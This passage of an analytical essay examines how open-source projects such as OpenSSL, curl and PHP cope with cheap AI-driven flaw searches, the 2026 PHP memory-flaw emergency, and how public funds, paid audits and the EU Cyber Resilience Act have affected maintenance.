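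Audit records would show how many times a project has been examined. Some projects have them, and Mozilla's Cargo Vet keeps a list of code that nobody has vetted. But such records are rare and seldom include which files an auditor read or for how long. Public records also omit audits that companies keep private.

Repeat discoveries would help show how hard the flaws are to see. Suppose two skilled people search the same package independently. One finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with five in common. The first person found a third of the second person's flaws, so she probably found about a third of all the flaws. That suggests about 60 in total, of which the two have found 30. If they had 12 in common, the estimate would be 25, of which they had found 23. The flaws would then be easy for a skilled person to see, and if they were ten years old, probably no skilled person had looked before.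 The method assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. When some are much easier, both people find those, and the estimate is too low.

Such evidence exists only in pieces. Two teams found Heartbleed within two weeks of each other, which suggests that several people could find it once they looked. Provos found his own flaw again with three other AI models, including one with publicly downloadable weights. But Anthropic had already disclosed the flaw, so he knew there was something to find and where. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* mentions researchers who ran simple AI searches over programs they had once examined themselves and found severe flaws they had missed. This is direct evidence that people looked and missed flaws, although it is an anecdote about unnamed people.

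The number of flaws found per hour of search would also help show how well a package has been examined. The first few hours should turn up several obvious flaws in a package that skilled people have never looked at, but few in one that has been searched well. Until recently, it was hard to compare packages this way because human searchers differ, but an AI model is more consistent. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used a short script to prompt Claude to look for a flaw starting from each file of a project in turn, and then to check each report. Provos puts the cost of auditing a project with his own system at tens to low hundreds of dollars.

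Someone could run the same search, with the same budget, on 100 very popular packages and 100 obscure ones of similar size and age. If the popular packages yielded fewer flaws, that might only mean better programmers wrote them. The age of the flaws would help distinguish better programming from more examination, because better programmers would leave fewer flaws in code of every age, while long examination should reduce the old flaws most. For a fair comparison, the researchers would also have to publish the false alarms. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that Anthropic hasn't disclosed how often Mythos flagged sound code, so outsiders can't work out its success rate.

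No one seems to have published such a comparison yet. It will also get harder to make, because each flaw that maintainers fix after an AI search removes some evidence of how well people had examined the code before.

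## When finding flaws is cheap and repairing them is not

Nobody paid for the $200,000 audit in the earlier example because each user would gain only $50 from it. In 2026, searching for flaws became much cheaper. At $40, near the low end of Provos's estimate for an AI search, even a user who would gain only $50 should pay for one, regardless of what other users do. An AI search may be less thorough than a good audit, but at that price free riding no longer explains why nobody searches at all.

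A search ends with a list of suspected flaws, though. Somebody then has to decide whether each one is real and how much harm it could do, and write a repair that breaks nothing else. Only people who know the code well can do this work, and like the audit, it is open to free riding. OpenAI says its models find flaws faster than defenders can fix them and calls patching the new bottleneck, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026).

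### The load on OpenSSL

In 2025, OpenSSL's security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month. It now receives as many as 70, according to an Infosecurity Magazine article written from inside the project. Over 12 months, OpenSSL received a little over 400 vulnerability reports, or about 33 a month, so 70 looks like a recent peak. Of the 400 or so reports, 43 led to a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws.

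The other nine in ten reports still took time. The article points out that a false report can take more expert attention than a true one. An engineer can show that a flaw is dangerous with one working attack, but to show that it is harmless she has to rule out every attack she can think of.

If each report takes four hours to read, 400 reports take 1,600 hours, most of one person's working year. That is about 37 hours of reading for each published flaw, before anyone starts on the repair. At 70 reports a month, the reading would take 3,360 hours a year, and the one and a half or two active maintainers OpenSSL had before Heartbleed would have had almost no time for anything else.

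### Cheap to send, costly to read

The person who sends a report does none of this work. For years curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, paid people who reported real flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped the payments at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send badly researched reports, many of them written with AI.

A rough calculation shows why the reward had become a problem. Suppose a project pays $1,000 for a real flaw. If a report takes $200 worth of the sender's time, it is worth sending only if she thinks it has more than a 20% chance of being right. If an AI tool writes it for $5, that threshold falls to 0.5%. If one report in 200 is right and each takes the maintainers four hours to check, they spend 800 hours for every real flaw.

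Ending the payments also takes them away from people who find real flaws. A deposit that the project returned for every valid report would be more selective. With a $100 deposit, the sender in the example would need nearly a 10% chance of being right for a report to be worth sending. But a deposit would discourage honest newcomers, and volunteers would have to handle the money.

Duplicate reports are harder to discourage, because they are correct. In 2026, Linus Torvalds complained about how many of them the Linux kernel's security team was receiving from people who used the same AI tools. If 50 people run the same model on the same code and each reports the same ten flaws, the maintainers receive 500 reports. The 490 duplicates add almost nothing, although if many people find a flaw in the same month, attackers will probably find it too.

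People who report flaws can't easily avoid sending duplicates, because security reports stay private until a fix is ready and they can't check what others have already sent. A public list would solve this problem but also help attackers. How much it would help them depends on how easily they could run the same search themselves.

Sharma's tragedy of the commons does fit here, because someone who sends a report has little reason to care how much of the maintainers' time it takes.

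PHP's figures resemble OpenSSL's. Its security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 21 October 2026, and in the same period worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes a report as an unproven claim, so maintainers have to find out which reports are true. PHP also receives nearly twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, some of them from AI-assisted programmers, but doesn't have twice as many contributors to review them.

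### PHP's audit, and what it led to

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's 2024 audit, and the security company Quarkslab carried it out. The audit took almost two months, according to OSTIF, the non-profit that organised it. Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues at Quarkslab audited only part of PHP. They worked from an agreed list of functions, including the one that generates random numbers, and kept some extra tasks for any time left over.

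Quarkslab reported 27 findings and rated two as high severity, six as medium, nine as low and ten as informative. The Foundation counted three high and five medium, according to a message on the Openwall (2025) mailing list. heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reported that the auditors considered the code's general security good.

By the Foundation's account, the flaw that caused the emergency of October 2026 was not among the findings. A developer paid by the Foundation saw the first signs of it in 2024 while repairing another problem that Quarkslab had reported. PHP limits the memory each web request can use. When a request reaches the limit, PHP abandons whatever it was doing and jumps straight to its clean-up code. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that if PHP was still building a piece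 of data, the half-built data stays in memory and the clean-up code treats it as complete.

For instance, PHP might have recorded that a list has ten entries but filled in only six when memory ran out. The clean-up code would then process all ten, treating whatever bytes were in the last four places as real entries. An attacker who could choose those bytes and make memory run out at the right moment might be able to run their own code on the server. In 2024 someone on the project suggested that such an attack could exist, but nobody found a way to carry it out.

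### Why the repair stalled

The security team worked out several repairs but could not choose between them. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), one would break existing programs, another would give attackers a new way to crash servers, and a third would force changes to thousands of extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and was afraid of shipping the wrong repair. Flaws with obvious consequences got attention first, and work on this one stopped and restarted for months. Greig writes that officials "took no action" in 2024, which is too strong if the Foundation's account is right.

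The consensus rule may have caused much of the damage. Suppose a team has five members, and each has an independent 70% chance of accepting a given repair. All five will accept it only 17% of the time, while at least three will accept it 84% of the time. Real colleagues influence each other, so the gap may be smaller, but when every option has a serious drawback, one cautious member can still block them all. The Foundation reports that the security team has started changing its process so that a majority can decide.

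The Foundation called the delay a "structural failure" and blamed both the decision process and a lack of resources. Few people know PHP's engine well enough to repair it, and they had many other duties.

Reports differ slightly on how many people the PHP Foundation employs. Its executive director, Elizabeth Barron, told Reuters that she was its only full-time staff member and that it had 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. Politico reported two full-time employees and 13 contractors. Both counts total 15, so they probably include the same people and classify one of them differently. That person might be Volker Dusch, who, according to daily.dev, leads the Foundation's new security team in a six-month full-time role.

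The total also fits the Foundation's records. The Foundation had 11 contracted developers at the end of 2025 (PHP Foundation, 2026), and Dusch and two others who joined during 2026 would make 14, if nobody left. These 15 are not everyone who works on PHP, since the Foundation wrote about 42% of the changes to PHP's core in 2025.

During the delay, users could not tell from the PHP Foundation's audit announcement what remained open. In April 2025, the foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) announced that the developers had "addressed all identified issues". That may have been true in the sense that the memory problem was not one of the auditors' findings. But Quarkslab had withheld the details of one high-severity finding because its fixes were "complex and in progress" (auditors' report, quoted in PHP Architect, 2025), and its CVE entry was still unpublished a few days after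 the announcement. That finding may be unrelated to the 2026 flaw.

### Twelve days to an attack, ten weeks to a repair

The security company Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a working attack that needed no password and no special conditions. It had the same root cause as the 2024 problem, and OpenAI reported that root cause the same day. Another security company, Wiz, found another way to attack on 24 August, and OpenAI found more in September.

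Two teams reported the flaw on the same day, much as Heartbleed was discovered twice within two weeks, but the same-day reports are weaker evidence that the flaw was easy to see. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), researchers in the programme used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so both teams may have used the same tool. Anthropic's Claude Mythos had also scanned PHP earlier in the year, but the Foundation credits Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with making the full impact clear.

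The repair became the Foundation's top priority on 11 August and was released on 21 October, 71 days later. The work took about six times as long as the search that produced the first attack. Several people worked on it full time, and eventually through weekends and around the clock. The same release fixed a second, related flaw, in which an error could leave PHP using memory that belonged to an earlier request.

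The team had planned the release for 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, and Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack. The Foundation moved the release up to 21 October, but no earlier, because companies that package PHP for their own users were still preparing the update. Early on 21 October, before the release, one of those companies, Chainguard, published software containing the fix. The Foundation says this let attackers study the fix while everyone else waited.

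Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline any systems they could not update at once, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Greig reports that companies and governments took down hundreds of sites. The Korea Times' *What to know about the AI-detected security bug* (2026) describes disrupted government services in the United Kingdom, Finland and Japan.

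Barron said two days later that the Foundation had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws before the announcement. DonanımHaber's *İnternetin yüzde 70'ine güç veren PHP, sadece 1 çalışanla ayakta kalıyor* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, thought attackers might have. Attackers certainly exploited the flaws afterwards. Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that suspected China-linked hackers used them to break into a network affiliated with the US government.

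### Known and left unrepaired

During the last two years that PHP's flaw existed, a public agency had paid for an audit, skilled people had read the relevant code, and the maintainers knew that something was wrong. Most explanations of neglect in shared software assume that nobody examined the code, which was true of PHP's flaw only in earlier years. Reuters reports that the flaw existed for a decade, while Wiz says "decades". A public record of audits might have prompted OpenSSL's users to act, but it would have shown PHP's users that an outside company had recently examined PHP and thought well of it.

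Free riding still helps to explain why so few people were available to make the repair. Suppose the work after 11 August took four engineers ten weeks, at $100 an hour. That is $160,000, or about a third of a cent for each of the more than 50 million servers that the flaws exposed. But while outsiders could have paid for an audit, they could not have paid for this specific repair, because the team had to keep the flaw secret. Users could only have paid in advance for maintainers to have spare time, without knowing what those maintainers would find.

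In 2024 the team knew of a defect and suspected that it might be dangerous, but did not know whether it could be turned into a working attack. Wiz described doing so as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Only a further, difficult search could settle the question, and in that sense PHP was still under-examined. Once the team had the answer, it chose a repair, although the trade-offs between the possible repairs were presumably much the same as before.

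Tom's Hardware raises the objection that the flaws might never have been exploitable without AI, which would make them effectively harmless until 2026. If so, it was reasonable to put other problems first in 2024. But that is the kind of safety Chlipala described, and it disappeared when searching came to take little effort. Any project that has set defects aside as impractical to exploit should therefore review them again. That would take up more of maintainers' scarce time, though an AI model could do a first pass.

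### Is repair now the limit?

Sistany argues that once flaws are easy to find, repair becomes the limit, so known flaws can stay unfixed. PHP's memory flaw is an excellent example, but the general claim conflates several kinds of work, each with its own shortage.

OpenSSL's figures are about assessing reports. Nine in ten reports needed no repair, and the Infosecurity Magazine article gives no count of real flaws awaiting one. PHP's repair stalled mainly because the team did not choose among the several candidates it already had.

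The worst shortfall may be in installing fixes. Cybernews reported that in November more than half of the exposed servers still lacked the October fix. According to the project's *News Archive* (2026), PHP 8.2 is the oldest version that gets regular updates, and the team published emergency fixes for three older versions mainly to help people who build PHP themselves. Tom's Hardware reports that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that are no longer supported.

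Greig cites a lower figure of about 15%, from an analysis that found outdated versions at no fewer than 758,000 of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. Servers can hide their version, so 15% is a minimum. He also cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of vulnerable systems may never receive the repair.

### Whether automated repair will catch up

OpenAI expects AI to speed up repair as well as search. *Daybreak* (2026) describes fixing software "at machine speed" and says OpenAI's models have already produced repairs for critical flaws in major browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel. Fast repair is plausible for many flaws. A model could write and test a repair as short as Heartbleed's in minutes.

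PHP's memory flaw is a different sort of problem. Another repair written by an AI model in 2024 would only have added to the options the team disagreed about. A more helpful tool would have tried each candidate repair on thousands of extensions, reported which extensions broke and rewritten them. That might have made the most disruptive repair practical, although extension developers would still have had to accept the changes.

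Speeding up one step of a job can save no more than the time that step takes. Suppose a real flaw takes 40 hours of work, with 10 for assessment, 10 for writing the repair, and 20 for choosing an approach, testing it and coordinating the release. If AI removes the 10 hours spent writing the repair, the job still takes 30 hours, and the team can handle a third more flaws. If AI also cuts assessment to one hour, the job takes 21 hours, and the team can handle nearly twice as many. By comparison, OpenSSL's monthly reports and enquiries rose nearly eightfold.

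OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that finding flaws does not protect anyone by itself, and the programme pairs AI research with security engineers who review the findings. At PHP, AI helps check reports and group those with the same cause, but the PHP Foundation says a person makes every decision and works on every repair.

The evidence since October is mixed. In November, PHP 8.5.13 repaired 18 flaws with CVE numbers and more than 100 other bugs, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. The team had published 15 CVEs in the 16 weeks before the October release. The November list includes the two October flaws, so as few as 16 of the 18 may be new. Even so, the team was repairing flaws several times as fast as before, though it had more people by then and may have been clearing a queue. Several of the new flaws were critical,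 so the search was still finding serious problems.

A better test would be to count the confirmed flaws awaiting repair at each project and measure how long they have waited. If the typical wait gets shorter while reports keep rising, automated repair is catching up. Projects have good reason not to publish details of open flaws, but publishing only their number and median age would help attackers very little.

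Faster repair also increases the risk to users who are slow to install it. Attackers can work backwards from each published fix to an attack on the old code, and AI models make this easier. An administrator who updates once a year might previously have missed 10 serious repairs in that time, but would miss more than 200 if the team now publishes 18 a month.

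## What funds, paid audits and legal duties have achieved

In 2024, a company could have paid for more PHP engineers, but PHP's other users would have benefited without paying. Companies can reduce this problem by pledging money together. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, created the Core Infrastructure Initiative to collect such pledges. It did so on 24 April 2014, 17 days after OpenSSL announced Heartbleed.

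Amazon, Google, Microsoft and nine other companies joined the Core Infrastructure Initiative at the start, and the Linux Foundation (2014) announced five more in May. *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (Kerner, 2014) reports that the Initiative had raised $5.4 million by the end of that month. Silicon UK's *Linux Foundation’s CII Continues To Fund Open-Source Security Efforts* (2015) gives a total of about $5.5 million over three years. If the 17 companies paid equal shares of that, each gave about $108,000 a year.

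A joint pledge helps with companies that would contribute if enough others did, because none of them has to go first, but it doesn't help with companies that expect someone else to pay. Marquess had appealed to the whole Fortune 1000, and 17 companies joined the Initiative. Their $1.8 million a year, spread over several projects, was less than the $3 million that his six full-time developers would have cost for OpenSSL alone.

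The first funding went to OpenSSL, to OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote computers, and to the Network Time Protocol, which synchronizes computers' clocks. OpenSSL's share paid the salaries of two full-time developers. The Open Crypto Audit Project, which Matthew Green had co-founded, received money to audit OpenSSL's code.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

By December 2014, OpenSSL had 15 project members and four full-time developers, two paid by the Initiative and two by donations, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020). The paper also counted the vulnerabilities reported in OpenSSL up to the end of 2019.

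| Period | Vulnerabilities reported | Per year | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Heartbleed | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 2014 to 2016 | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| 2017 to 2019 | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 flaws in the middle row were in code written after Heartbleed, so people found 86 older flaws in three years. They had reported about seven a year in the four years before Heartbleed, and at that rate finding 86 would have taken about 12 years. Walden concludes that a low count of known vulnerabilities may only mean that a project puts little effort into finding them.

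It is harder to say how much of this the money caused. Walden fitted one trend line to the months before Heartbleed and another to the months after, and measured the jump between them. Code changes rose by about 122 a month, from about 46, and the number of people making them rose by about 14 a month, from about 7. But the money, the publicity and the new volunteers all arrived at about the same time, so this method can't separate their effects.

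Some of the other jumps mean less than they seem to. For measures of code quality, Walden first chose the dividing date, February 2015, by looking at the graphs. The project reformatted all its code that month, and the deepest nesting of instructions inside other instructions fell from 13 levels to 7. Reformatting does not repair flaws, though it makes code easier to read, which should help the next auditor.

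The money has most clearly helped with work that volunteers had put off for years. The Initiative supported the team's first in-person meeting, where members drafted a release plan, a style guide and a security policy. From July 2014, a core member had to approve every change. The number of automatic tests rose from 42 in the version current at Heartbleed to 152 in the 2019 version. These are mostly improvements in change review and upkeep.

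### What the auditors read

The OpenSSL audit came closer to a whole-system audit but still did not cover everything. Ritter, one of the auditors, told Threatpost that it would concentrate on certain critical areas and would not be comprehensive. Reading all of OpenSSL once would have taken more than two years of full-time work, and the organisers warned in their ICM Conference slides, "Schedule, funding, or quality: Pick 2".

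The first phase of the audit included the large-number arithmetic used in encryption and the code that reads certificates. The second covered the code for encrypted connections, where the Heartbleed flaw had been. OpenSSL (2016) reported that the auditors found no defect of moderate or higher severity in any released version. Walden lists four potentially serious findings. Two might have let an attacker run code, and two might have let an attacker crash a server. Both accounts can be right if those flaws were in unreleased code or turned out to be less dangerous than the auditors feared.

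Only one published OpenSSL vulnerability report credits the audit team, while nine credit OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source projects. Most OpenSSL reports do not name a method, so these counts are incomplete, but they suggest that the audit found a small share of the 86 old flaws.

OpenSSL has since had at least two more paid audits. One, published in 2019, focused on support for a new version of the encryption rules and on changes to the random number generator. The auditors found two flaws that could have let attackers crash servers, and the OpenSSL team fixed them before release. The other, announced by OpenSSL (2024), focused on the package's general encryption code. The flaws from 1998 to 2000 that AI searches found in 2026 were still there after all three audits.

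Auditing the riskiest parts first makes sense, but a user who hears that OpenSSL "has been audited" may assume that someone read all of it. If auditors published a list of the files they read and the hours they spent on each, users would know what remained unread, and the next funder could start there. Without such a list, each new team may choose the same obviously critical code.

### Paying for maintenance out of taxes

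Germany pays for shared software with public money, so its taxpayers can't free ride, although people in other countries still can. The economics ministry started the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and the Sovereign Tech Agency has run it along with other programmes since November 2024. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *Germany launches program to bring open source maintainers into standards bodies* reported that the fund had invested €37.3 million so far. That is about 45 cents per person in Germany, or roughly €200,000 for each of the fund's 187 projects.

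Most of this money pays for maintenance and improvements. The fund paid curl's developers, for example, to work through 122 known bugs. In May 2026 it awarded KDE, which makes a desktop for Linux, €1,285,200 for testing, security and other core work (Linuxiac, *KDE Lands Over €1 Million Investment for Open Source Desktop Work*). Some of its grants pay for work similar to the features that OpenSSL's customers bought. In December 2026, the Sovereign Tech Agency agreed to give the FreeBSD operating system another €464,160 to help it handle important business workloads (Dickison, 2026, *Sovereign Tech Agency commissions additional 464,160 € of FreeBSD Improvements for Enterprise*).

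KDE and FreeBSD are well known, as are Arch Linux, Samba and FFmpeg, which Linuxiac also lists as recipients. This supports the objection that grants favour famous projects. In Help Net Security's *KDE gets over €1 million investment to strengthen security and core infrastructure* (2026), the Agency's technical director gives KDE's prominence as a reason for the grant. Small projects may also lack anyone with time to write an application.

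Paying for popular software is often right, though, because an audit that helps a million users is worth more than one that helps a thousand. But fame is a poor guide to use. Few people outside programming had heard of Log4j before December 2021, although it was widely used. Data on 12 code repositories that the fund supported early on are somewhat reassuring. They scored lower than other important repositories on GitHub stars, which people give to projects they like, but higher on the number of repositories that depend on them, so the fund's early choices, at least, were not simply the most famous projects.

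The Agency also paid for PHP's 2024 audit, but the government spends far more on software written in PHP. *Digital Sovereignty Is Written in PHP* (Bergmann, 2026) reports that Germany is spending €108 million over four years to move federal websites to a PHP application. Of this, €73.2 million is for moving and relaunching the sites, €26.88 million for development and support, and €8 million for operations. By comparison, the PHP Foundation received $730,534 from all its contributors in 2025.

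Bergmann says he isn't using these two numbers to argue that PHP deserves better treatment, but they suggest a simple way to pay for maintenance. If the government had added 1% to the project's budget for PHP, the extra €270,000 a year would have raised the Foundation's 2025 income by about two fifths. Such a rule would also tie payment to use, so officials wouldn't have to judge which software deserved a grant.

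Other European governments may start to share the cost. The European Commission's open-source strategy, published in June 2026, includes a proposal for a European Maintenance Instrument, according to *How the EU’s Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* (Gates, Givropoulou and Karhu, 2026). All three writers work for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open source. They cite the Commission's figure of €264 billion a year for the EU's spending on information technology. One ten-thousandth of that would be €26.4 million a year, nearly three times what Germany's fund has spent in an average year.

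### What changed in the funded projects

In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) estimated the effect of the German fund on four of its earliest projects: curl, tools for the Fortran and Ruby programming languages, and PyPI, the site from which programmers download Python packages. She is a data scientist at the Agency, so she was evaluating her own employer. She used 62 similar repositories that the fund had not supported to estimate what would have happened in the projects' 12 repositories without the money.

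| Activity per quarter | Estimated effect of funding | Chance of a result this strong if funding had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| New issues (bug reports and requests) | +249% | 0.01% |
| Accepted changes | +176% | 4% |
| Individual edits to the code | +144% | 0.6% |
| Closed issues | +127% | 16% |
| People contributing | +3% | 93% |
| Releases | −48% | 6% |

Domenech Burin gives the first three percentages, and the other three come from applying her conversion to her remaining estimates. She concludes that funding produces more activity but finds no evidence that it brings in new contributors or clears the backlog faster. The result for contributors is a problem if maintainers' time is the main shortage, because more work by the same few people doesn't create a reserve for emergencies. Her conclusion about the backlog is less secure, because the estimate for closed issues is large but uncertain.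 With only 12 repositories, the study might not have been able to confirm an effect even if funding had more than doubled the number of closed issues.

The increase in work after the grants is also unsurprising, because the fund paid people to do it. None of these measures shows whether the code has fewer flaws or whether anyone examined it as a whole. Domenech Burin suggests that the projects the Agency shortlisted but couldn't afford to fund would be a better comparison group. She couldn't use them because they hadn't agreed to let researchers use their data. If they did agree, someone could run the same AI search for flaws on both groups before and after the grants.

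### Paying security engineers

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund for open-source security, pays for people as well as audits, including OpenSSL's 2024 audit. Zhou (2026), in *Open Source Security: A Strategy, Not a Cost*, reports that the fund has made more than 70 grants since 2022, worth over $20 million. Zhou manages open-source funding at Amazon's cloud business, so this is a funder's view.

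Her best example is PyPI. From 2019 the site let people protect their accounts with a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Few package authors turned it on, and for four years nobody had the job of getting them to. Alpha-Omega then paid for a security engineer, Mike Fiedler, who made the step mandatory in stages and ran a campaign to explain the change. Now everyone who publishes a package on PyPI uses it.

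"When you pay someone, it becomes their responsibility," Zhou writes. Payment would then reduce both free riding and diffusion of responsibility, which naming a reviewer may also have reduced at Meta. Zhou calls such results "proof" that money can buy security. PyPI is good evidence that a paid person can finish a job that others left undone. However, PyPI's second login step keeps thieves out of authors' accounts but does not reveal flaws in the packages that honest authors publish.

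In March 2026, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave another $12.5 million, which Alpha-Omega and a sister organisation will manage. GitHub belongs to Microsoft and DeepMind to Google, so the money comes from five separate companies. Several of them sell the AI models that people use to find flaws and write reports. The gift can therefore be seen as partial compensation for the work their products create for maintainers.

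According to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation secures $12.5 million to strengthen open source security*, Alpha-Omega co-founder Michael Winser hopes to bring AI security help to "hundreds of thousands of projects". Split among 200,000 projects, the $12.5 million comes to $62.50 each. That might pay for one cheap AI search per project, but not for repairs. Zhou says maintainers have patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of flaws AI has recently found. The money will do more if it goes to a few hundred projects that are short of people. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, warned in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

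These funds' starting dates support the complaint that money arrives only after disasters. In the Linux Foundation's *Newly formed Core Infrastructure Initiative is the industry’s collective response*, the founders called their project "galvanized by the Heartbleed OpenSSL crisis". Germany's fund and Alpha-Omega both started in 2022, just after the Log4j emergency. But once a fund exists, it can act earlier. The Initiative paid for work on OpenSSH, which had not caused the crisis, and the Agency paid for an audit of PHP two years before PHP's own emergency.

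A more serious problem may be that the funding is temporary. The Initiative's companies made three-year commitments, and the German fund's contracts run for 6 to 24 months. Flaws in large open-source projects go unnoticed for about four years on average, and projects keep adding new code. A single grant can pay to clear a backlog but not for continuing examination.

### Whether money goes with better security

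In April 2024 the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, published *O$$ security*, a study of whether open-source projects with general funding, not tied to a security goal, are more secure. It covers the 1,000 most popular packages in each of two collections, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. The researchers used one program to check whether each project had money from sources such as GitHub Sponsors, through which people and companies pay developers. They used another, Scorecard, to mark each project's security out of 10, based on practices such as reviewing changes and running fuzzers.

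In Python, projects funded by any of three sources scored on average about a point or more higher than unfunded projects. In npm, some kinds of funding were associated with higher scores and others made no difference. Sponsoring a project's individual developers did not seem to help. The researchers concluded that more money "kind of" brings better security.

The researchers could not tell whether funding or good practice came first, since a well-run project is more likely to ask for money and get it. Tidelift, one of the funders, also requires projects to publish a security policy, which raises their Scorecard mark. The researchers recorded only whether a project had each kind of funding, not how much, so a project with $500 could count the same as one with $500,000.

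The study has a more basic limitation for audits. The researchers point out that finding and removing flaws through an audit probably wouldn't improve a project's Scorecard mark. A project that spent an afternoon writing a security policy could gain more points than one that spent $200,000 on a thorough audit. Scorecard is useful for checking good habits, but a funder who judged grants by it would have little reason to pay for a whole-system audit.

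Tidelift followed 26 projects for 20 months while paying their maintainers to improve the projects' Scorecard marks, in a study the Atlantic Council also describes. The marks rose steadily, while those of other projects stayed flat or fell. But 55% of the maintainers were either neutral about continuing the work without pay or unlikely to do so.

Rass, Pinzger and colleagues (2026), in *Security Incentivization*, tested this in a university course in Austria. The 84 students worked in 14 teams, each building a multiplayer game for Android phones. The title uses the word "micropayments" for the rewards, but students earned bonus marks, not money. Eight teams could earn the bonus by reducing the problems that three automatic security scanners found in their code, and the other six by improving general code quality.

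The typical team with the security bonus ended up with 5 scanner findings per 100 lines of code, against 8 for the others. Rass and colleagues report this difference as significant, but it stopped being significant once they allowed for whether the code ran on the phone or on the server. Timing is also a problem, because the security teams' server code already had only about a third as many findings as the other teams' by the end of the first stage of the course, when nobody could yet earn a bonus. The security teams may have started early because they knew a bonus was coming, or they may have been better programmers.

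Rass and colleagues also divide each team's findings per line at one stage by the figure for the stage before. For server code, this ratio averaged 4.9 in the security teams and 2.7 in the others, which they take as a sign that the security teams put in more effort. But a ratio above 1 means that the code got worse, and the differences were not significant. The experiment gives at most weak evidence that bonuses improve security, and it measured security only with scanners, which had missed Heartbleed.

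### Repairs for paying customers

Between May and July 2026, companies and foundations announced at least five coalitions to deal with the many flaws that AI models were finding. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat; Athena, from the security company Chainguard; Akrites, from the Linux Foundation; OSERA, an alliance of financial firms; and NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance. The US government also launched a programme, Gold Eagle, to receive flaw reports and coordinate repairs. Chainguard's head of security said that banks had contacted the company because they could now find flaws they weren't equipped to fix. Red Hat says Lightwell is for its own business customers. Selling repairs avoids free riding, because people who don't pay can be left out. Everybody else will benefit only if the coalitions also send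 their repairs to the public versions of the code, and it is too early to know how often they will.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Donors can stop giving at any time, but the EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts legal duties on manufacturers, meaning companies that sell software, or devices containing software, in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, send more detail within 72 hours and submit a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

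Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to ship products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of their components, test the products regularly and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Manufacturers will also have to take due care when they build outside components, including free ones, into their products. If they find a flaw in a component, they must tell its maintainers and deal with it in their own product. If they write a fix, they must share it with the maintainers.

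The Act has lighter rules for open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report attacks on software that it helps to develop, but the authorities cannot fine it. Volunteers who publish code without making money from it have no duties under the Act.

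The Act does shift some of the repair work to companies that profit from shared code. From December 2027, a company that sells a device containing a flawed package will have to deal with the flaw itself instead of waiting for volunteers to fix it. Any repair it writes will be available to the maintainers, who can pass it on to all the other users. The maintainers will still have to find time to check it, though, and the Act doesn't require anyone to pay them for that.

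It will probably do less for audits. Suppose a manufacturer uses 300 outside packages and spends two hours checking each, or 600 hours in all. In two hours, someone can look up a package's known flaws and see whether it still gets updates, but can't read much of its code. If 100 manufacturers use the same package, they will spend 200 hours on it in total, mostly repeating the same checks. At $250 an hour, that is $50,000, a quarter of the cost of the $200,000 audit, without any of them examining the whole package.

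Manufacturers would do better to pool the money. The Act lets the European Commission set up voluntary programmes to certify the security of open-source software, so many manufacturers could rely on one examination. But a company that can rely on a certificate others have paid for has a reason not to contribute. The programme could charge every manufacturer that uses the certificate, as long as the fee is less than each would spend doing the checks alone.

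The duties also don't apply to most of the people who were exposed in October. The Act generally doesn't cover a company that runs its own website on PHP, because the company isn't selling a product. A manufacturer that makes reasonable checks has presumably met its duty even if a hidden flaw remains, so it has a reason to choose the cheapest checks that would satisfy a regulator.

The number of fixes manufacturers send to maintainers in 2028 will be a good early test of the Act. If it rises sharply, the Act is making companies contribute work they used to leave to others. If maintainers mostly receive questionnaires about their security practices, companies will have passed some of the work of complying back to them.

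## Shared training and test datasets

AI developers share datasets as well as code. They use some to train models and others, called test datasets or benchmarks, to score them. Bad training data rarely lets an attacker into a computer, but a model can memorise a stranger's address from the data and repeat it. A faulty test can make a model look better or worse than it is.

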